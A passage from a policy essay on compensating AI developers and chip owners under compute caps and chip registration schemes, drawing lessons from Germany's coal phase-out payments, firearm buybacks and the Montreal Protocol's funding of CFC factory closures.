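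A payment for restricted computing could work this way if the payment and the restriction both depended on the same declared figure. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and must idle a quarter of the number it declares. It loses 4 for each idle unit, so each unit it declares costs it 1. Without payment, it saves 20 by declaring only 80 units. If the government pays 2 per declared unit, the developer gains 20 by declaring 120, because it collects 40 more and loses only 20 more from idling five extra units. If the government pays 1, the developer gains nothing by declaring too much or too little.

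The motives to overclaim and to hide computing cancel exactly only for a developer that loses 4 per idle unit. A developer that loses 2 still gains by overclaiming, and one that loses 8 still gains by hiding computing, although the payment halves what it saves on each hidden unit, from 2 to 1. A single rate therefore reduces both kinds of dishonesty without ending either, and it works best when developers lose similar amounts per idle unit.

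Applying this to AI would require each developer to make one declaration to one agency. If separate agencies enforced the cap and paid the claims, a developer could give a low figure to one and a high figure to the other. Inspectors would have to confirm that the idle chips work and belong to the developer, because a developer could otherwise meet a larger obligation with broken or borrowed hardware. The regulator would also need to know roughly what an idle unit costs a typical developer. These measures would do little to deter a secret run that might put a developer ahead of every rival, because the computing in such a run is worth far more per unit than the payment rate.

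### Auctions and the number of bidders

With an auction, the government does not have to estimate losses. Each developer bids the lowest payment it would accept in return for being restricted, and the government takes the lowest bids until it has enough developers. Suppose ten developers would lose 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the government needs five of them. If it pays every winner the lowest rejected bid, a developer can do no better than bid its true loss, because its bid decides whether it wins but not how much it receives. The five developers with the smallest losses win and receive 60 each. Competition limits the overpayment, but the government still pays 300 for losses totaling 150.

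In an auction where the lowest rejected bid sets the price, four developers bid their expected losses of 20, 40, 60 and 80. If the government needs only three of them, it pays each of the three 80. If it needs all four, there is no rejected bid to set the price, and every developer can ask for the most the government will pay. A cap on the largest training runs would probably have to cover every leading developer, since any developer left out could overtake the rest, so the developers would have no reason to compete on price.

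When there are only a few bidders, they can also agree to bid high. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, conclude that auctions will not work where a few companies own most of the coal plants, and favor incentives for scrapping or converting the plants instead. In Chile, where ownership was concentrated, companies that scrapped a coal plant received a loan to build renewable energy.

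### Germany's coal exit

Germany has used both auctions and negotiation to set payments for closing coal plants. A 2020 law set a deadline of 2038 for ending coal-fired electricity. Owners of hard coal plants and a few small lignite plants could bid for payments to close early. Lignite is a low-grade coal burned close to the mine, and two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90% of Germany's lignite capacity. The government negotiated with them because it doubted that two owners would compete and because closing a plant also affects its mine. Owners could not hide their power stations, so the German case is evidence about overclaiming losses, not about concealment.

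In the auctions, owners named a price per megawatt of capacity and winners received what they had bid. The law penalised waiting by lowering the maximum price over time and, if too few owners bid, requiring the oldest plants to close without payment. From 2027 all remaining closures would be compulsory and unpaid.

| Auction | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity accepted (MW) | Accepted bids (€ per MW) |
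|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047 to 150,000 |
| Second, 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 0 to 59,000 |
| Third, 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000 |
| Sixth, 2022 | 698 | 472 | 98,000 |
| Seventh, 2023 | 542 | about 280 | 45,000 to 85,200 |

Competition kept prices down at first in Germany's coal phase-out auctions. The average accepted bid in the first auction was €66,259 per megawatt, against a permitted maximum of €165,000, according to *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), a notice from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. No winner in the second auction received more than €59,000, against a maximum of €155,000. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) attributes this to competition.

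The third auction attracted too few bids, so everyone who bid won. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) gives an average price of €102,799, more than 50% higher than in the first. TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022) reports that the sixth auction had only one eligible bid and that the owner received the legal maximum. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* argues that owners who expect little competition have no reason to bid their true loss, so the government learns little from their bids about what closure costs them.

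Low bids don't prove the money was well spent either. Some owners bid zero, which suggests closing early cost them little. Winners of the first auction had only a month to stop operating, and Srivastav and Zaehringer report concerns that the money went to plants that were about to close anyway. A developer could likewise accept payment for cancelling a training run it had already decided to abandon.

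Lawmakers had fixed the falling maximum price two years before electricity prices soared in 2022, and many owners then stood to lose more by closing than the auction could pay them. By January 2023, the owners of 12 plants that had won payments, with 40% of the capacity bought, had declared a temporary return to the market under an emergency law. The value of computing may change even faster than that of electricity, so a maximum price written into an AI law could soon be out of date.

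The first five auctions were still cheaper than individual negotiation, according to Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen. They calculated that these auctions cost about €700 million for 10 gigawatts, or roughly €70,000 per megawatt, as Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) reports. After seven auctions, owners of 41 plants had won payments, and the regulator had ordered three other plants to stop burning coal, with no payment to their owners, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

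### The negotiated payments to RWE and LEAG

The negotiated payments were €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, or about €295,000 and €263,000 per megawatt of capacity on the closure list. That is around four times the average in the early auctions, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the companies would receive the money over 15 years and had to spend it on restoring their mines. At the 7.5% annual discount rate used in Germany's calculation, the payments come to about €152,000 and €85,000 per megawatt. Lignite plants are also cheap to run, so their owners may have had more profit to lose.

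Germany needed the European Commission's approval because European Union law restricts government aid to companies. To justify the payments, Germany submitted a model of the companies' lost profits. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the decision that opened an investigation, shows how much the result depended on distant years. The model put RWE's lost profits at €1.525 billion in present value, slightly more than the €1.337 billion that the payment was then worth. Excluding four plants due to close after 2030 reduced RWE's loss to €0.64 billion. Counting only plants closing by 2030 reduced LEAG's loss from €1.291 billion to €0.37 billion.

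The Commission doubted that plants would have run for as long as the model assumed, up to 70 years in RWE's case. The model also used a 2018 forecast in which the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide was $25 in 2025. The actual European price averaged €53 in 2021 and €81 in 2022, which would make burning lignite much less profitable. For LEAG, Germany had included coal from two mine extensions that the authorities had not yet approved. Without them, LEAG's loss was no larger than its payment, by Germany's figures.

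Germany later replaced RWE's calculation. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) describes the new version, which excluded profits from more than three years after a plant closed and took electricity and carbon prices from exchange-traded futures contracts. Electricity prices had risen so much that the estimated loss from eight plants closing by 2025 was €2.2 billion, more than the payment, which was worth €1.7 billion. The plants closing after 2030 had accounted for more than half of the loss in the original calculation but added nothing to the loss in the new one.

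RWE's payment stayed at €2.6 billion even after the company agreed to close three large plants eight years earlier than planned, and the Commission approved it in December 2023. Germany justified the same payment with two calculations that attributed much of the loss to different plants and years, so a company or government has a lot of freedom in how it justifies a figure. This doesn't show that RWE lied, and RWE argued that the payment was less than its real loss.

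The Commission approved LEAG's payment in November 2025 on different terms. LEAG receives €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, regardless of when it stops burning coal. It can receive up to €550 million more only if its plants would have been profitable beyond their closure dates, according to the news agency dpa. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that a formula will determine the lost profits when each plant closes. The government therefore doesn't have to rely on a forecast made decades ahead.

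### What an AI payment could be based on

The cost of the developer's chips is the easiest basis to check, because the regulator can compare the developer's invoices with the manufacturer's sales records. A developer might still inflate this cost by agreeing a high price with a friendly supplier and recovering the difference in another deal. The chips' value also depends on accounting rules. Chips that cost 30 two years ago are worth 10 today if the accounts spread the cost over three years, and 20 if they spread it over six. The larger problem is that the cost of equipment may have little to do with the loss. RWE would have written off the whole cost of its 14 oldest plants by their closure dates, and the other two would have been worth about €570 million in its accounts when they closed, less than a quarter of the payment.

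A regulator could base the payment on past revenue, which appears in audited accounts and which a developer cannot easily change afterwards. The regulator should choose a period that ended before anyone expected the scheme, since companies may otherwise expand an activity to be paid for stopping it. But revenue is a poor measure of an AI developer's losses. It includes income from older models that a cap on training would not affect, and excludes potential income from models that have not yet reached customers. The payment would therefore be too low for a fast-growing company and too high for one already losing customers.

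Forecast profit comes closest to what the developer loses, but it is the easiest to inflate. Even for power stations, with decades of operating records, the estimate depended heavily on assumptions. Germany could at least take prices up to three years ahead from a busy futures market. A regulator has no such market for the profits of an unreleased AI model, so it would have to rely largely on the developer's own forecast.

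A regulator can estimate the loss without relying on the developer's own account of its business by multiplying the number of idle chips by the price that cloud providers charge for similar ones. If developers can easily rent out spare chips, this is a minimum estimate, because a developer that expected to earn less from using the chips itself would have rented them out. A developer could inflate its claim by declaring broken chips as idle or by renting out chips for which it was receiving compensation, but inspectors could check for both. A large cap would also change the rental price. Germany adjusted for a similar effect by assuming that electricity would have been 1.7% to 3.2% cheaper if the lignite plants had stayed open.

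The rental price would still underpay the developers with the most to gain from hiding. In the two-developer example, the rental value of the restricted computing is at most 20, because otherwise the low-loss developer would have rented out its chips. A payment of 20 would leave the high-loss developer 60 short. The regulator could add a later payment, as Germany did for LEAG, using a formula based on facts such as the sales of rival models released during the restriction. A developer caught hiding activity before then would forfeit the later payment.

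## Paying owners to register or hand over AI chips

Governments could avoid forecasting lost profits by paying for the chips instead. The most explicit proposal to pay chip owners is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out terms on which a coalition led by the United States and China could halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require official approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce those limits, and one way to find out is to pay owners to come forward.

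### The duty to declare chips

The treaty covers any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to put every such cluster in a facility declared to the coalition, where inspectors could monitor its use. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Splitting a cluster into smaller groups to escape the rule would be a violation.

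Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because of how long training takes. They estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore easily break the approval rule, but a banned run would be impractical. A banned run takes 117 days with 100 chips and 12 days with 1,000. The limit also spares hobbyists, since very few individuals own 16 chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall, perhaps to eight, although smaller clusters are harder to find.

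Owners would usually keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place if the government could secure and monitor it. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to a larger site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome. It probably isn't for a university department that runs existing models, but a company that works with confidential medical records might object to inspectors. An owner planning a secret training run would lose the main benefit of having the chips.

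### What owners would receive

An appendix to the treaty suggests "Storage and Compensation Programs" to encourage owners to cooperate. The government could buy chips outright, or owners could retain ownership and house them at a monitored site, perhaps with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues give no prices and do not discuss whether an owner who hid some chips would have to return the money. They also mention that the US government could seize chips for public use, which would require compensation.

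Outright purchase is the simplest payment, but it becomes expensive for large sites. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre would cost about $3.1 billion, enough to buy 6,250 16-chip clusters. The government would also pay for equipment it could easily have found without the owner's help.

Housing the chips in a monitored site costs much less, because the payment only has to cover the move and the owner's loss of control. But subsidised electricity might be too small an incentive. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running 16 of them all year takes about 98,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, free power is worth just under $10,000 a year, or 2% of what the chips cost. That might persuade an owner who doesn't object to monitoring, but it would do little to deter cheating, since an owner caught with hidden chips would lose only a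 small benefit.

The reduced price for broken chips has to compete with what a repairer would pay. Suppose a working chip sells for $30,000 and the repair costs $10,000. A repairer could pay almost $20,000 for the broken chip, so an owner would accept $5,000 from the government only if selling to the repairer seemed risky. The treaty adds to that risk by treating a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Only an owner who had declared the chip, however, would have to explain where it went.

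### Why compensation suits small clusters

Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chip clusters of different sizes. One of their tables covers a government's search within its own borders, and the other covers checks on other states. The ratings are their own judgments and do not come from a trial. The following table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where a method has none.

| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
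|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Compensation | – | – | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Compensation, for checking other states | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
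| Planned time to register clusters | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |

In a domestic search, compensation becomes more useful as sites get smaller and harder to detect by satellite. Satellites can detect the waste heat from a data centre with 100,000 chips, and sites of that size are often in the news. The owner gains nothing by refusing to declare one, because the government already knows where it is. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 16 average American homes, so electricity records and satellite images would not distinguish them from an ordinary small business. To find them, the government would depend on sales records, informants and the owner's declaration.

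Another reason to pay small owners is that someone with a single cluster either declares it or doesn't, so a payment equal to the gain from hiding it is always enough. A large developer could hide only part of what it has, declaring most of its sites and concealing one, which can cost far more to prevent.

The compensation scheme has no rate for a single chip because the treaty doesn't aim to register them individually. The treaty also lets an owner keep a group of up to 16 chips outside the monitored sites. An owner of 20 chips might therefore sell five privately instead of declaring the cluster, even though the treaty forbids splitting it. A government could make this less tempting by buying individual chips at the same price per chip, however many the owner has.

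The treaty's deadline is hard to reconcile with the timetable in its appendix. Governments would have 120 days to place every covered cluster in a declared site, yet Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years. Owners are supposed to report these clusters within the first 100 days, and for most of the two years a government would depend heavily on owners' willingness to report them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with the largest clusters first gives others more time to hide chips.

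They expect compensation programmes to make up a large part of the domestic effort. That may be true if the effort is measured by the number of clusters, but most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so a programme could reach thousands of owners and still cover only a small share of the country's computing power. Those owners' chips would still matter, because 100 of them could complete a banned run in four months.

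Scher and colleagues rate compensation as somewhat useful for checking on other states, at every cluster size in the table, but say that nobody can rely on it. A government can share its purchase records with foreign inspectors, who can compare them with the register. The payments do not affect a government that wants to run a secret project, because it would be paying itself to give up its own chips. It could also tamper with the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments may be able to make companies under their control falsify records. Scher and colleagues therefore rate whistleblowers and supply records higher for international checks.

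### Other plans for registering chips

Most other proposals would require owners to register chips but would not pay them to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central register that sellers and buyers would update at every sale, and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year. It also suggests registering data centres that do not yet contain AI chips, because their owners could convert them. One possible threshold is one megawatt of power, about as much as 1,000 H100s use.

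*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census of existing chips using manufacturers' records and any government registers. Governments would then recall some of the chips and fit them with mechanisms that can verify or limit their use. An owner who gets a working chip back loses less than one who surrenders it, and so requires less compensation. The owner might still want payment for the interruption, and for any loss of resale value if buyers prefer chips without the mechanism.

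AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, has strict rules for chips but apparently no payments to their owners. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander compares this to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and keep records at their own expense. The plan does offer middle powers a share of computing power as a condition of joining.

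In his 2026 paper, Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing from cloud providers. He does not propose payments. His approach would reduce the number of small clusters that a government might later have to find or buy, but it would not help with existing ones. Renting chips for several years might also cost a small company more than owning them.

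### Compulsory firearm buybacks

No government has yet tried to buy back AI chips, but several have bought back guns. In a compulsory buyback, the government bans a type of gun, pays owners who surrender theirs by a deadline, and prosecutes those it later finds with one. Owners who meet the deadline usually cannot be prosecuted for having had the gun. As with small clusters of chips, officials often do not know who has the guns, and they cannot search every building.

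Australia banned pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996. The government paid for banned guns at published prices based on market values, and funded the scheme by temporarily raising the health care levy on incomes. Owners handed in roughly 650,000 guns during a year-long amnesty that ended in September 1997.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019. The government paid owners 95%, 70% or 25% of a gun's listed price, depending on its condition. An amnesty ran until 20 December 2019, after which anyone who still had a banned gun risked up to five years in prison. Owners handed in about 61,000 guns or had them modified to comply with the law.

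The United States banned bump stocks without compensating their owners. These devices let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The rule, published in December 2018, gave owners until late March 2019 to destroy their bump stocks or surrender them to the federal firearms agency. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024.

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 | US bump stocks, 2019 |
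|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | List price based on market value | 25% to 95% of list price | None |
| Number surrendered | About 650,000 | About 61,000 | Fewer than 1,000 around the deadline |
| Estimated stock | Perhaps 3 million guns of all types | 55,000 to 240,000 banned guns | 280,000 to 520,000 |
| Share surrendered | About a fifth of all guns | A quarter to nearly all | Less than 1% |

The number of bump stocks surrendered in the United States is a poor measure of how many people obeyed, so these figures are weak evidence that payment makes a great difference. Owners could legally destroy a bump stock at home, and nobody counted how many did. One retailer alone had about 60,000 destroyed. Bump stocks were also cheap accessories, so an owner had little reason to travel to a government office to give one up without payment.

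Even in the countries that paid, nobody can calculate compliance accurately. Several Australian states had kept no register of rifles and shotguns before 1996, so the number of banned guns was unknown. The figure of one-fifth is a share of all guns, including the many that remained legal, so it is not a compliance rate. New Zealand licensed gun owners but did not register most of their guns. In 2020 its Auditor-General found that the police had managed the scheme well, but was unable to say how effective it had been because estimates of the number of banned guns varied so widely. Owners gave up almost all of the banned guns if the lowest estimate was right, but only a quarter of them if the highest was.

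Payment was also only one of several things that changed at once. Owners had an amnesty, faced prison if they kept their guns, and had just seen a massacre on the news. Some would have complied without the money. In 2017 Australia held another amnesty without compensation and collected about 57,000 guns in three months, far fewer than in the buyback. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money either, because the buyback followed a new ban on a large class of legally owned guns and the 2017 amnesty did not. A better test would be to offer different prices in otherwise similar regions, but none of these countries did so.

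Canada's experience suggests that a promise of payment may achieve little until owners believe it. The government banned about 1,500 gun models in May 2020 and said it would buy the guns back, but repeatedly extended the amnesty for owners who still had them, eventually to October 2026. Businesses could not claim payment until late 2024, and surrendered about 12,000 guns in the first round. In autumn 2025, a trial for individual owners in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, aimed to collect 200 guns and received 25. The government then gave owners nationwide until the end of March 2026 to apply. It budgeted for about 136,000 guns, so late applicants might receive nothing.

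The trial was small, and several provinces and police forces opposed the programme, so the low number may reflect politics more than the payment offered. The delays still gave owners a reason to wait, because while the amnesty lasted they could keep their guns without fear of prosecution and expect the same payment later. Extending the deadline for declaring chips would create the same incentive, and owners would also earn money from the chips in the meantime.

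### Which owners accept the money

Buybacks tend to attract the least valuable equipment first. If everyone receives the same price, people gain most by handing over property that is old, damaged or rarely used. Kuhn and colleagues (2002) compared handguns from voluntary buybacks in Milwaukee with those used in killings and suicides, and found that the surrendered guns were more often old, small-calibre revolvers. Compulsory schemes should have less of this problem because keeping a gun becomes a crime, but owners still compare the price with what the gun is worth to them.

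New Zealand reduced the problem by paying less for guns in poor condition. A chip buyback could similarly pay for working computing capacity, which officials can measure with a standard test. The owner of an old chip with a quarter of an H100's capacity would then receive a quarter of the H100's price, and would gain nothing by handing over old chips in place of new ones.

However, a test measures only the chip, not what the owner intends to do with it. Suppose three owners each have 16 H100s. The first leaves them idle for much of the year and would accept $200,000 for them. The second rents them out and would accept $500,000. The third is secretly using them to develop a training method that could be worth $5 million. By offering each owner $500,000, the government would get two-thirds of the chips, but not the cluster that concerns it most. Raising the offer to $5 million to get that cluster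 would mean paying the first owner 25 times, and the second 10 times, what they would have accepted.

A buyback also appeals most to people who intend to obey the law anyway. Licensed gun owners had given the police their names and could lose their licences, while someone who had bought a gun illegally had less to lose and more reason to avoid officials. Universities, start-ups and companies with audited accounts would be the equivalent of licensed owners for chips. An owner who bought chips through smugglers might fear that claiming the payment would expose the purchase. An amnesty would reduce that fear, but it would also reward someone who broke the law.

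Paying these owners is still worthwhile if investigators would otherwise spend time tracing their chips. Suppose sales records show 10,000 chips in small clusters and investigators can trace 1,000 a year. Without a buyback, each chip has a one in ten chance of being traced within a year. If owners hand over 8,000 chips, the chance rises to one in two for each of the remaining 2,000. An owner who initially ignored the payment may then decide that hiding is too risky.

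### How chips differ from guns

That increase in detection depends on having a list of chips to trace. Australia and New Zealand had no complete list of banned guns, so they could not subtract the surrendered ones and investigate the rest. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, server makers and distributors. A government could compare the serial numbers in those records with those of the chips it receives. It could then use the unmatched chips to measure compliance and list buyers to visit, although some of the chips would have changed owners.

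Owners also gain less from hiding chips in storage than from hiding guns. A stored gun can work just as well decades later, but a stored chip earns nothing and loses value as newer models come out. Alexander estimates that the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster worth $500,000 would be worth $245,000 after two years. To profit from hidden chips, the owner therefore has to run them, which uses electricity and usually requires customers or staff who might talk.

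The same fall in value makes a fixed price list risky. If the government offered $500,000 for the cluster throughout the two-year search, an owner could use it until the last month and then collect more than twice its market value. The offer should instead fall by at least 3% a month to keep pace with the market. A faster fall would encourage owners to declare early, much as Germany's declining maximum price encouraged owners to close coal plants sooner. The government would need to be able to revise the schedule, since a chip shortage could push prices up.

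If a government paid more than the market price, dealers could also import chips, or buy them from exempt owners, and sell them to the government at a profit. New Zealand's police could check that a seller had a gun licence, but most guns had no record of when the owner acquired them. A government buying chips could pay only for those whose serial numbers matched a purchase the owner had made before the announcement. Owners of undocumented chips would then have no reason to hand them in, so the government might offer them a lower price and immunity from prosecution.

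Finally, owners who hand over their chips lose income as well as hardware. Most gun owners used their guns for sport or hunting, so a payment close to the resale price nearly replaced what they lost. A company that rents out its chips may also lose its customers, and the resale price does not cover that loss. Letting the company keep its chips at a monitored site avoids much of this loss, because it can keep serving those customers. An owner with lawful uses for its chips may then have so little to gain from hiding them that a small payment is enough.

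## Paying developers to limit their use of computing power

Under a compute cap, a company can keep its chips and its customers, but the cap limits how it may use the chips. The regulator then needs to know what each chip is being used for as well as where it is. Most proposals for such limits offer developers no cash. They soften the limit by letting developers keep selling access to their models, giving them tradable permits, or allowing them to do more research if they show they can do it safely.

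### Reserving computing for customers and safety research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that each developer spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, about as much as spending another 5% on them directly. The percentages are examples, and the group would start the safety share at around 5% until auditors learned how to enforce it.

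Under this rule, the developer gives up research that might have put it ahead, but it keeps its revenue and the government pays nothing. It would have to report how much computing goes to each use and publish the results of its safety work, along with most of the code. It would also have to agree not to train on its customers' data or buy data produced by other companies' AI systems. Without that promise, a developer could sell computing to a friendly company, count it as customer service, and take the output back as training material.

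A developer could greatly expand its capabilities research by mislabelling a small share of its chips. A developer with 100,000 chips would be allowed to use 5,000 for research on capabilities and would have to reserve 70,000 for customers. If it used another 5,000 for that research but recorded them as serving customers, it would double its capabilities research while cutting its service to customers by only 7%.

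AI Futures Project's specific claim about concealment concerns the safety share. A developer that passed off capabilities research as safety research would have to publish it, so it would pay for the computing while its rivals shared the benefit. The group doesn't claim that customer revenue makes developers more honest. Like a cash payment, that revenue would deter cheating only if the regulator could take it away, for example by suspending sales. A three-month suspension would cost a developer with annual sales of $10 billion about $2.5 billion. It would also hurt every business that relied on the model, so developers might doubt that a government would impose it.

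The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. Above a threshold, developers would have an incentive to move computing and staff to customer service, new applications, or research on safety and on society's defences. IFP argues for this on grounds of safety and economic benefit, but leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. If the incentive were a subsidy, taxpayers would fund it, and a developer could collect it by renaming a project. For example, a team training a more capable model on biology data could describe its work as a new medical application.

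### Taxes and tradable allowances

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard limit on the computing each company uses for research and development, a progressive tax on amounts just below that limit, and a separate cap on single training runs. Research in total uses about ten times as much computing as final training runs, according to one estimate he cites, so a cap on training alone would leave most of it unrestricted. Developers would pay the tax and lose some research. They could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely, which would compensate them with a right to use more computing. It would also give them a reason to hide test results that weakened their case.

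Suppose the first 20 units of research computing are untaxed, the next 20 are taxed at 0.5 each, and the 20 after that at 1 each. A developer using 60 units owes 30. If it falsely records 20 of them as customer service, it saves 20. If it splits itself into three companies with 20 units each, it saves 30. Calero warns about both tricks. As a rough check, he suggests subtracting customer use from all the computing a company owns, although a developer that exaggerates its customer use would pass. He keeps the cap on single training runs partly because a large run is harder to disguise as something else.

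The tax could reduce concealment, though Calero doesn't present it that way. Under a hard cap, a developer that hides one unit of research gains whatever that unit is worth to it, say 5. If it could do the research openly and pay a tax of 1, hiding it would save only 1. The tax therefore limits what a developer gains from concealment, except above the hard cap, where it can't pay to do more research.

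Tradable allowances work in a similar way, because a developer that hides a unit of computing power saves at most the price of the allowance it could have bought instead. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for AI. Each year a government would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use to run their models. A company's allocation would be the amount of computing it performs, multiplied by a standard for power per unit of computing and by an adjustment factor. With 1,000 units of computing and a standard of 0.09 megawatts, a company would receive 90 one-megawatt allowances before adjustment. If allowances traded at $1 million each, these would be worth $90 million. Companies that use less power than the standard could sell their surplus allowances to those that use more.

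The scheme would leave training uncapped because Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to slow dangerous research. A developer short of allowances would therefore have a reason to record computing used to serve customers as training. If the cap applied to research instead, developers would have a reason to record research as serving customers. The formula also rewards overreporting, because a company that reported 1,200 units instead of 1,000 would receive 18 extra allowances to sell. The adjustment factor could encourage honesty, since a government could lower it for companies that broke the rules the year before. Those companies would lose part of a valuable allocation, much as they would lose a conditional payment.

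Trading allowances works less well for AI computing than for carbon dioxide emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but Calero points out that a unit of computing is more dangerous in frontier research than in a start-up. If developers could trade research allowances, the one closest to a powerful new model would probably buy the most.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | What developers report | Gain from mislabelling |
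|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: fixed shares | Developers, in lost research | Computing by use; published safety work | More capabilities research |
| IFP: incentives to shift resources | Taxpayers, if the incentive is a subsidy | Research above the risk thresholds | Reward for unchanged research |
| Calero: cap and progressive tax | Developers, in tax and lost research | All research computing, across related companies | Lower tax and more room under the cap |
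| Bornstein and Bedi: tradable allowances | Companies that have to buy allowances | Computing and power used to run models | Fewer allowances to buy, or more to sell |

All four depend on the regulator noticing fairly small amounts of hidden research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 technical improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more hardware than eight H100s. The estimate leaves out failed experiments, and the hardware used in such work has been doubling roughly every year. Even so, a developer hiding 1% of a large cluster could continue much of its research.

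### The Multilateral Fund and China's CFC factories

No government has tried any of these schemes on AI, but for more than thirty years governments have paid chemical companies to stop making harmful gases. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Richer countries finance the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries with the cost of complying.

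China was the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, making about 95,800 tonnes a year by 1997. The World Bank (2014), which managed much of the spending, at first financed companies one at a time. This was slow and expensive, and gave nobody control over the national total, since one factory could expand while another closed. From 1997 the Bank paid for reductions across whole industries. Companies bid for contracts each year, and those asking the least per kilogram won. Inspectors certified that old equipment had been dismantled. The Fund provided $440 million, or about $4.40 per kilogram of production eliminated, though the money also helped companies that had used the chemicals switch to other chemicals.

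The last six CFC factories closed in July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline. Global Policy Forum reports that 31 factories making CFCs or halons, a related group of chemicals, had already shut with support from the Fund. The programme succeeded in shutting the factories it paid to close.

A later deal covered HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) announced up to $380 million for China to end HCFC production by 2030. The money also covered idle capacity, which prevents an owner from closing one production line and starting up an idle one. China agreed to dismantle the lines, and ACHR News (2013) reports that plants receiving money could not switch to making HCFCs as an industrial raw material, a use that the treaty does not control. This condition addressed the risk that plants would mislabel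 controlled production as raw material.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11, one of the banned gases, was used mainly to make foam. Countries reported producing almost none after 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the amount left in the foam shrank.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead. They measured the gas in air from remote stations. Its concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so this pointed to a new source in the north. After 2012, high readings of CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii also began to coincide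 with high readings of other industrial gases, carried on winds from eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as fifteen years earlier. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

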